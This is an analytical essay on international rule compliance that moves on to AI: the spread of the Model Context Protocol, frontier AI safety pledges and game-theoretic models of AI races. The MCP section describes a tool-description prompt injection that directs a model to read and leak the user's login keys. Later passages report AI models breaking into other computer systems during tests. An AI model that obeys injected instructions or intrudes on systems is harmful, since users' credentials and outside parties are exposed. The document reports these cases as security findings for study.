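The ten-country example treats all countries as equals, but American pressure was important in both the tanker and ozone cases. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, built inequality into a theory of financial rules. She assumed that the leading financial centre, usually the United States with Britain, adopts a new rule for its own reasons and won't withdraw it if others refuse to follow. What happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and on whether their failure to copy it harms the leading centre:

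| | Others have reason to copy | Others have reason not to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to copy does serious harm to the leading centre | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help | Money laundering: the leading centre applies pressure, mostly through an international body that can penalize |
| Failure to copy does little harm | Accounting for share listings: markets spread the rule, and the international body matters little | Sharing information about securities fraud: little convergence expected |

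Capital rules require banks to hold a cushion against losses. Once the main financial centres had adopted a common rule, a bank under weaker rules looked risky to do business with. By 1994, 92 per cent of the 129 countries in a survey used a similar method. Accounting rules spread because companies wanted to sell shares in New York. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz restated its 1993 results so that it could do so, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion.

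Rules against money laundering spread slowly because bank secrecy attracts business. The US Congress first let the president cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American payments system. This power achieved little, partly because officials feared retaliation and the growth of rival payment systems. In 1989, industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' laws and publicly warns banks about countries that refuse to cooperate. Turkey changed its laws after the task force sanctioned it.

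Information sharing fits Simmons's predictions worst, as she acknowledged. She expected little agreement, but by the end of 1997 American regulators had more than ninety bilateral arrangements. She concluded that she had probably underestimated how much foreign refusals to share information hurt the United States.

Her account of money laundering identifies a problem that also affects shipping. Each country that gives up bank secrecy leaves more customers for the rest, which can then charge more for it. Each time a register expels sanctioned tankers, they have fewer flags to choose from, and the remaining registers can charge them higher fees. Defection therefore becomes more profitable as more countries comply, which is the reverse of a tipping point, and exclusion has to outweigh that growing reward.

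Tanker equipment and airline oversight belong with money laundering because, in all three cases, states with powerful markets cared about the rule and penalized those who ignored it. The typology leaves out cases like travel bans, where the state best placed to apply pressure does not want to. Unjustified bans can do serious harm by discouraging honest reports of outbreaks, but the United States is among the countries that impose them. The typology also assumes that the dominant state moves first, whereas the country with the largest network was slow to adopt the radio phrases that others already used.

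### What the records can and can't establish

An aviation score of 69 per cent is a share of audit questions, while the 90 per cent for tankers is a share of ships, so one cannot rank them against each other as rates of compliance. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question the scores that governments give their own health preparedness, because governments can manipulate them. Chayes and Chayes thought nobody could measure compliance with international law as a whole. They asked how one would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

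Wealth also complicates comparisons between countries. Rich countries tend to have better aviation audit results and stronger laboratories, but they also have more trade to lose and more foreign regulators watching them, and these causes are hard to separate. Comparing two duties of the same country is safer, so the two tanker rules and the different parts of the aviation audits are better evidence here than any ranking of states.

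States choose which treaties to join, which creates a further bias. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states keep a treaty because they signed it or signed it because they already meant to behave that way. She re-examined Simmons's earlier research on a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict ordinary international payments, and disputed how much the promise itself had changed their behaviour. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promise when circumstances change. They also criticized von Stein's statistical method and argued that states' choice of whether to join explained little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

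Better statistics on signatories can't correct for the absence of rules that never reached a treaty. Chayes and Chayes themselves observed that governments may refuse strict rules and settle for looser ones when they doubt that states will comply. For instance, the amended health regulations do not oblige a country to lift a travel ban, so there is no record of how states would treat such an obligation.

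## AI so far: connection protocols spread quickly, safety pledges are kept unevenly

No treaty on AI safety is old enough to have a compliance record like those for tankers or airlines, but AI companies already share rules for coordination and for safety. They adopted a common protocol for connecting their models to other software within months, though nobody would have punished them for not using it. They have also signed several sets of safety pledges, and have kept the older ones only in part.

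### The Model Context Protocol

A language model can write an email, but it needs a link to a mail program to send one. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and outside tool, so six applications and 100 tools would need 600 connectors. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free common format for these links. If every application and tool supports it, 106 implementations are enough, one for each application and tool.

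The owner of a tool offers it through MCP by running a small program called a server. When an AI application connects, the two sides agree on a version of the protocol. The application requests a list of available tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The application passes this list to the model. If the model chooses a tool, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

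Anthropic's main rivals soon adopted MCP. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April, and Microsoft was building it into its products by May. OpenAI's customers could then use servers that other people had written for Anthropic's models. If supporting MCP takes as much work as writing 20 connectors, an AI company should write its own connectors when only ten useful tools support MCP, but adopt MCP once 1,000 do. More servers therefore give AI companies more reason to adopt MCP, which in turn gives developers more reason to write servers.

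Adopting a rival's standard is risky because the rival may later change it to suit its own products. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new body is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. The rivals had adopted MCP months before the handover, so neutral ownership can't explain that decision, but it gives them a reason to keep using it.

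At the handover, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to support the protocol. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Adoption by direct competitors is better evidence that companies benefit from using the same protocol. Competitors also moved toward a shared protocol for communication between AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Google published one in April 2025, and by September IBM had agreed to merge its competing protocol into Google's.

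MCP's security weaknesses spread along with it. A model reads the description of each tool, so an attacker can hide instructions there. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that appeared only to add numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read the user's private login keys and pass them on. Such an attack can work against many companies' applications because they all read descriptions in the same format.

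The original protocol also had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting. Its designers added one in March 2025, but server owners didn't have to use it. That July another security company, Knostic, found 1,862 servers exposed to the internet. It checked 119 of them by hand, and all revealed their list of tools without requiring a login.

The message format and the login check are parts of the same standard, but they create different incentives. Owners fix format errors because their servers don't work otherwise. A server without a login check still works, and leaving the check out saves its owner some effort while the people whose data it holds carry much of the risk. The phrase and the staffing rule in the American air traffic order differed in the same way.

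### Four sets of pledges

The safety pledges concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies and governments have agreed on four main sets since 2024:

| Pledge | Who joined | Main promises | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk and stop if a model exceeds them | The public can see whether a framework exists |
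| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Disclose risks, report incidents and be able to shut models down | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several large AI companies | Keep humans in control and share AI's benefits fairly | None |

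The Seoul commitments contain the most demanding promise. Companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But each company sets its own thresholds, so it decides how much the promise requires.

The six companies in the White House agreement are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that the controls cover a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking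 into other computer systems, which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did or tried to do during tests.

The agreement originally had no dates. In early December the companies promised to form their internal safety teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January and aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and there is no known penalty if the companies miss their dates (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

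An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as the classification societies that survey ships. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such assessments, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Shortly before the White House meeting, more than 100 researchers and others proposed conditions for independence in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions include that evaluators control what they publish, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. This would remove some of the pressure on an auditor, but a company could still pick an evaluator it expected to be lenient.

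Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists the signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to share information on serious incidents, but they committed only to exploring whether they need a new mechanism for cooperating on them.

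*Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris declaration by the day after the ceremony, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris and the White House texts. Google and Meta have therefore accepted auditors under the White House text but not the Paris promises on disclosure and shutdown.

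The Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles brought AI leaders together in September 2026, are the least demanding of the four. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped draft them, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. It lists companies that took part in developing the principles, while LaCasse describes those companies as signatories. The principles are so general that it would be hard to prove a company had broken them.

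### Cheap promises and costly ones

The three sets of pledges from late 2026 are too new to have a compliance record. The Seoul commitments are older, and by November 2025 eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a safety framework, even though writing one takes little effort compared with obeying it.

The most detailed evidence concerns eight commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and that Apple made in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 criteria and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on a criterion if its publications showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76 per cent and settled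 the rest with their colleagues.

On average, the companies met 53 per cent of the criteria. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50 each, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37, and Apple came last with 13. Several of the lower-scoring companies do not mainly develop models, so some of their promises hardly suited them.

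The scores varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the company's models can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 94% |
| Mark AI-made sound and images (only companies that make them) | 84% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
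| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |
| Share non-public information with governments | 13% |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0% |

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or benefited them. Reporting a model's abilities advertises it. All 16 companies met the forum criterion by belonging to a single government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government body direct access to their models. Labelling AI-made images takes real work, but it is partly a coordination standard because a label is more useful if other companies' software can read it. Six of the eight companies concerned sat on the steering committee of the same labelling scheme.

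Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it. Protecting them costs money and slows down a company's own researchers. Although the company gains by keeping its product from competitors, much of the harm from a stolen dangerous model would fall on other people. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this promise, and none met all three of its criteria. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but its own counts allow at most 21.)

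Cost does not explain all the low scores in the table. Companies of this size can cheaply offer rewards for reported weaknesses and support public education about AI, yet they scored low on both. The scores also depend on what companies choose to publish. They had promised to report publicly on only some matters, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft, so a zero doesn't prove that it left its weights unprotected. The low scores for costly promises are consistent with the incentive account, but they could also result from secrecy.

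The companies' own answers give a similar picture. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies had tested their models for dangerous behaviour, worked on watermarks and invested in safety research, but offered less evidence of sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report problems.

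Comparing these scores with the spread of MCP exaggerates the effect of cost, because people also notice errors in using MCP sooner than broken pledges. A developer who gets the protocol wrong finds out at the first connection. Researchers had to search for a long time to find out whether companies had kept a promise to "empower" a safety team, and the pledge did not define "empower".

### Companies that rewrite their own promises

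Under the Seoul commitments each company writes its own framework, so it can keep its promises by promising little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so many companies had left out promises that a competitor was willing to make.

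Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development. Several measured a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released, which would let standards slip for everyone if one company lowered its own. Seven of the 12 did not mention internal audit. These scores measure what companies promised on paper, so a careless company could outscore a careful one that published a short document.

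A company can also change its framework later. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks of seven companies, commitment by commitment. Where an existing commitment changed in substance, the company weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document in 75 per cent of cases. The table sets these changes beside the companies' scores on the 2023 pledges:

| Company | Score on 2023 pledges | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New commitments |
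|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta | 67% | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Naver | Did not sign | 11 | 4 | 9 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had the best scores on the 2023 pledges, but they also weakened the largest share of the commitments they changed. They may have had more to gain by loosening their commitments because they had promised more than their competitors, or the early frameworks may have contained details that turned out to be unworkable. The table also counts all changes equally, so removing a minor reporting duty adds as much to the count as giving up a promise to pause.

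Some changes made promises harder to check. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example a doubling, over the 2020–2024 rate. The new version gives the baseline only as "historical rates". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but later left outside testing to its own discretion.

Readers who relied on the companies' own summaries would have missed many of these changes. Zhu found that the summaries did not clearly identify 64 per cent of substantive changes, and gave no hint at all of 30 per cent. They left out or blurred 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. Anthropic marked every edit in five of its seven revisions, which lets readers see all the changes, but it did not do this for its largest revision.

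AI models from Anthropic, one of the companies assessed, did most of the coding for this study, and no second person checked it independently. The models' codes matched closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less closely on whether a summary had clearly announced the change. The finding about weakening is therefore more reliable than the figures on changes that weren't clearly announced.

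Anthropic explained its largest revision at length, including why it had loosened some commitments. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* in February 2026 that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone if competitors were racing ahead. A country that closed its CFC factories while others kept theirs open would have had the same complaint. The explanation may be sincere, but outsiders can't easily test it, because a company that just wanted fewer limits would give the same reason.

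### Can the companies police themselves?

Supporters of self-regulation argue that voluntary rules can change quickly and let companies try different methods before one becomes law. Wang and colleagues add that such rules can apply across countries with very different legal systems. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, called the White House agreement a positive step in many ways but thought it left some questions open. Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, although outsiders already inspect ships and aircraft, which are also complex.

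Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the White House agreement only "a start". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, companies lose nothing by following safety rules and will do so without enforcement. But on the day of the agreement, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had neglected staff warnings about security months before its systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball's summary of that report, executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

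Critics point out that the companies do not bear all the consequences of their mistakes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says that developers' unsafe decisions harm Americans and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary rules can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight supports them.

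Some safety pledges already have legal backing. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give regulators each update of their safety frameworks, and California requires large developers to publish theirs. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation under the Californian law, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because companies write their own frameworks, the fines also give them a reason to make their commitments vaguer.

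Such laws limit how much we can learn about states from the companies' record. A government can fine a company or keep its product off the market, and customers can leave it, but no authority has similar power over governments. States might therefore keep similar promises less well than companies do. But a government answers to its citizens for an AI disaster and does not have to beat a competitor to the next product release, so it could be more willing than a company to accept a costly rule.

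*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it is often unclear, even to customers and governments, whether companies do what their frameworks require. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. The White House agreement extends outside checks to six companies, but the auditors will examine each company's internal controls and report to a committee of that company's board.

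## Whether restraint in AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a matter of trust

Jared Kaplan said Anthropic loosened its commitments because competitors were racing ahead. A company in a prisoner's dilemma, which only penalties would restrain, could give that reason. So could a company that would gladly slow down if it had good evidence that its rivals were doing the same.

Whether restraint is a prisoner's dilemma or a matter of trust depends on how large the danger is and whom it would hurt. Suppose that racing ahead gives a country an advantage worth 10 but adds a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If the disaster would hurt only other countries, the country races however bad it would be. If it would also do the country 100 worth of harm, the expected loss is 5 and the country still races. If the harm would be 300, the expected loss is 15, so the country holds back. But holding back helps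 only if its rival does the same. If the rival builds the dangerous system anyway, the country runs much the same risk without the advantage.

Some researchers doubt that restraint in AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, because an AI system that nobody could control might harm the country that built it as much as any other. By contrast, most of the oil spilled from a tanker washes up on other countries' beaches.

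### Two companies and a safety level

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two AI companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a fixed speed between the two. No disaster can happen while both companies' technology stays at or below the safety level. Once the leading company passes that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk can rise as the company gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever of them caused it.

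A company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Its own capability has the larger effect, so both companies earn more if both advance. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means advancing without risk, exactly as fast as safety does.

In the simplest version, the yearly risk is the same however far the leader is above the safety level. Suppose that profits grow by 0.2 a year when both companies race, that safety advances at 0.5, and that the companies discount future profits at 0.3 a year. They start level with each other and with safety. Each company's future profits, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, are then worth

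joint pacing: 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5

joint racing: 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2 + yearly risk)

Joint racing is worth 6.7 at a risk of 0.05 a year and 4 at a risk of 0.15. The two choices are equally good when the risk equals the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing:

lower cutoff: (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.1

The upper cutoff depends on what a company's own progress adds to its profit, before subtracting the effect of its rival's. If its own progress at full speed adds 0.4 a year and its rival's takes away 0.2, then

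upper cutoff: (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2

| Yearly risk above the safety level | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.12 | 5 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.9 | Only pacing |

At a risk of 0.05, both companies do better by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The losses fall on outsiders, and the model leaves them out. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took some of those losses into account.

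Between the two cutoffs, the companies face an assurance game. Both prefer to slow down together, but each does better to race if it expects the other to race regardless. A company that slowed down alone would lose profit without gaining lasting protection, because the danger depends on the company that is ahead.

Above the upper cutoff, a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. It gives up profit growth of 0.2 a year but avoids a greater risk until the rival catches up.

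Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the companies give up less growth while waiting for it. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.08, and companies facing a risk of 0.05 could sustain joint pacing.

Companies that have raced too far may no longer want to stop. Suppose the risk is 0.15 and both have raced for a year beyond the safety level. They would have to pause completely for another year to let safety catch up, remaining in danger throughout. At that point, pausing and racing are each worth about 4. If they race any longer, they do better never to stop. Companies that firmly promise to slow down once AI becomes dangerous may therefore not want to keep that promise later.

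### What rivals can't see

The model so far assumes that each company can immediately see how capable its rival is. But AI companies often use new systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. With this delay, a company can race in secret, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the rival can no longer catch up.

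With the same numbers, the formulas show that at a risk of 0.12 a year, joint pacing can survive a delay of up to about a year. At 0.15 the limit is about three years, and above the upper cutoff joint pacing can survive any delay. Past the limit, each company gains by cheating although both would prefer that neither did, so secrecy has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. With a delay, joint racing also remains a possible outcome however high the risk, because a company that slows down alone does not hold back its rival.

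Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

Earlier research was less favourable to openness. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes developers skimp on safety. In a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, developers are unsure of one another's abilities. In both models, restraint becomes easier when the winner's advantage over the loser is smaller.

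The disagreement over openness probably comes from timing. In the 2016 model each developer decides once, so learning that a rival is close only increases the temptation to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a company can respond to what it sees, which makes cheating less attractive. Openness is therefore more likely to help if developers can watch one another continuously than if they can look only once before an irreversible decision.

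### An experiment with falling behind

In both models, players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The study analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that got furthest won a prize of 100, and tied companies shared it.

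Participants also earned money each round:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each player does better by playing unsafe, whatever the rival does, as with defection in a prisoner's dilemma. But unlike in that game, both players also get more when both play unsafe (2 each) than when both play safe (1 each), so on these payoffs alone neither has reason to regret a race.

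The dilemma comes from accumulating risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe end with a payoff of 59 each. Two who are always unsafe end with 68 each if there is no setback. Once the risk of a setback is included, they average about 61 if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. Two unsafe players therefore do worse than two safe ones only in the two groups with higher risk. Even in those groups, a player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect about 100.

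The experiment didn't support the predictions the researchers registered in advance. Participants were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and people who disliked gambling in a separate test didn't play noticeably safer. Later analysis found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. If the two were level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 per cent.

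The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also seemed to disappear when the participant's own last move had been unsafe.

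In the experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an uncontrolled AI could also harm the rival. The results therefore can't show whether a shared danger makes people more careful. They do suggest that people respond more to what their rival does than to the size of the risk, which would make trust harder to restore once somebody has started to race.

### Do states want to race?

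The usual argument for a race between states is that "if we don't build it, then they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the conclusion. The argument explains why a country should race if its rival does, but in a prisoner's dilemma the country would also prefer to race if its rival stopped.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, likewise argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma only if certain payoff conditions hold, though he is pessimistic about cooperation. A description of a risk is rarely enough to show which game it is. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, had an AI model match 604 multi-party AI risks to standard games. The model matched each risk to about three games on average, partly because it had been asked to be inclusive.

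Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma (another name for the assurance game). In their example, the American government considers losing control of AI as bad as China gaining a decisive military advantage. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence anyway, with one of those two results. If avoiding both disasters is all that counts, the United States should hold back whenever racing has more than a 20 per cent chance of causing either one. The government can reach this conclusion without caring about the rest of humanity. But the 20 per cent estimate depends on how much it trusts China to hold back too, and an official who put the chance at 80 per cent would probably race.

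Roussel and colleagues calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to pause. They assumed that a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing one. They measured the harm of a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, with the whole prize going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

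| Harm of a catastrophe, if winning safely is worth 1 | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, even if the other pauses |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Do whatever the other does |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, even if the other races |

If the advantage from winning is 30 per cent smaller, the first threshold falls to 0.8. A government that expects to share in the benefits of its rival's AI therefore has more reason to pause.

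The results are less encouraging when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Once the harm exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what its rival does, but the weaker state keeps racing until the harm exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival tries to overtake it. Reassurance won't help in that range, because the weaker state wants to race even when it is sure the leader has paused.

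Supporters of racing think that a lead is worth the risk, or even that it makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of its lead to spend more time on safety. The models partly support this, since a leader can slow down more easily than a state that is behind.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence first without going to war. They also doubt that the American government would use its lead for safety if it won the race. Others they cite think spies would soon wipe out any lead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it might start if it came to believe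 that the United States was. In an assurance game, such a belief can start a race that neither side wanted.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reads China's intentions differently. According to Roussel and colleagues, it pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced more than $53 billion in investments and a plan to develop superintelligence. It concluded that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

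Some people doubt the danger itself. James Fearon has questioned whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. A government that shares these doubts would see only disadvantages in restraint, so it would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

Much of this dispute is about the size of the danger rather than game theory. Surveys of AI researchers don't settle how large it is. Roussel and colleagues cite one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Governments can also disagree. If one puts the yearly risk at 0.05 and the other at 0.15, the first wants to race anyway, and better evidence about the danger might change its mind but inspections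 would not.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement on military AI would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military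 AI*, 2026).

These stated preferences are weak evidence of what either government would do. A government that hoped to race while its rival slowed down would also call for safety, especially if it were behind, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. Trump may oppose regulation because he thinks the danger is small, or because he thinks the lead is worth the risk.

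Actions are usually better evidence of a state's preferences than statements, because states give something up to take them. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. This suggests that the United States values its lead, but a government that would prefer joint restraint might do the same if it didn't trust China. Observers therefore can't easily tell from such restrictions whether a state wants to race or would stop if it trusted its rival.

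The agreement on military decisions doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Governments also give up little by following it in peacetime, since they generally want to control their own weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Talking may still help if the problem is trust. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could reassure a government that would hold back if its rival did, but it would do little to restrain one that wanted to race whatever its rival did.

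### Where companies are a poor guide to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, their model assumes that both companies earn more when both advance, whereas two states that care only about being stronger than each other gain nothing by advancing together. The model's lower cutoff falls towards zero as the rival's progress comes to matter as much as one's own. Even a small shared danger would then make joint restraint better for both states, but each would still be tempted to get ahead. Military rivals may therefore have more reason than companies to want an agreement, and more reason to fear that the other will break it.

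States can also hide more than companies can. In the model, a company earns nothing from a new capability until it deploys it, and then its rival sees the capability. A state could use a secret AI model for years to break into foreign computers or design weapons. Its rival might then take much longer to find out than the one to three years that joint pacing survived in the example. An outside evaluator could shorten this delay, but a government would have to let foreigners, or people foreigners trust, into some of its most sensitive laboratories.

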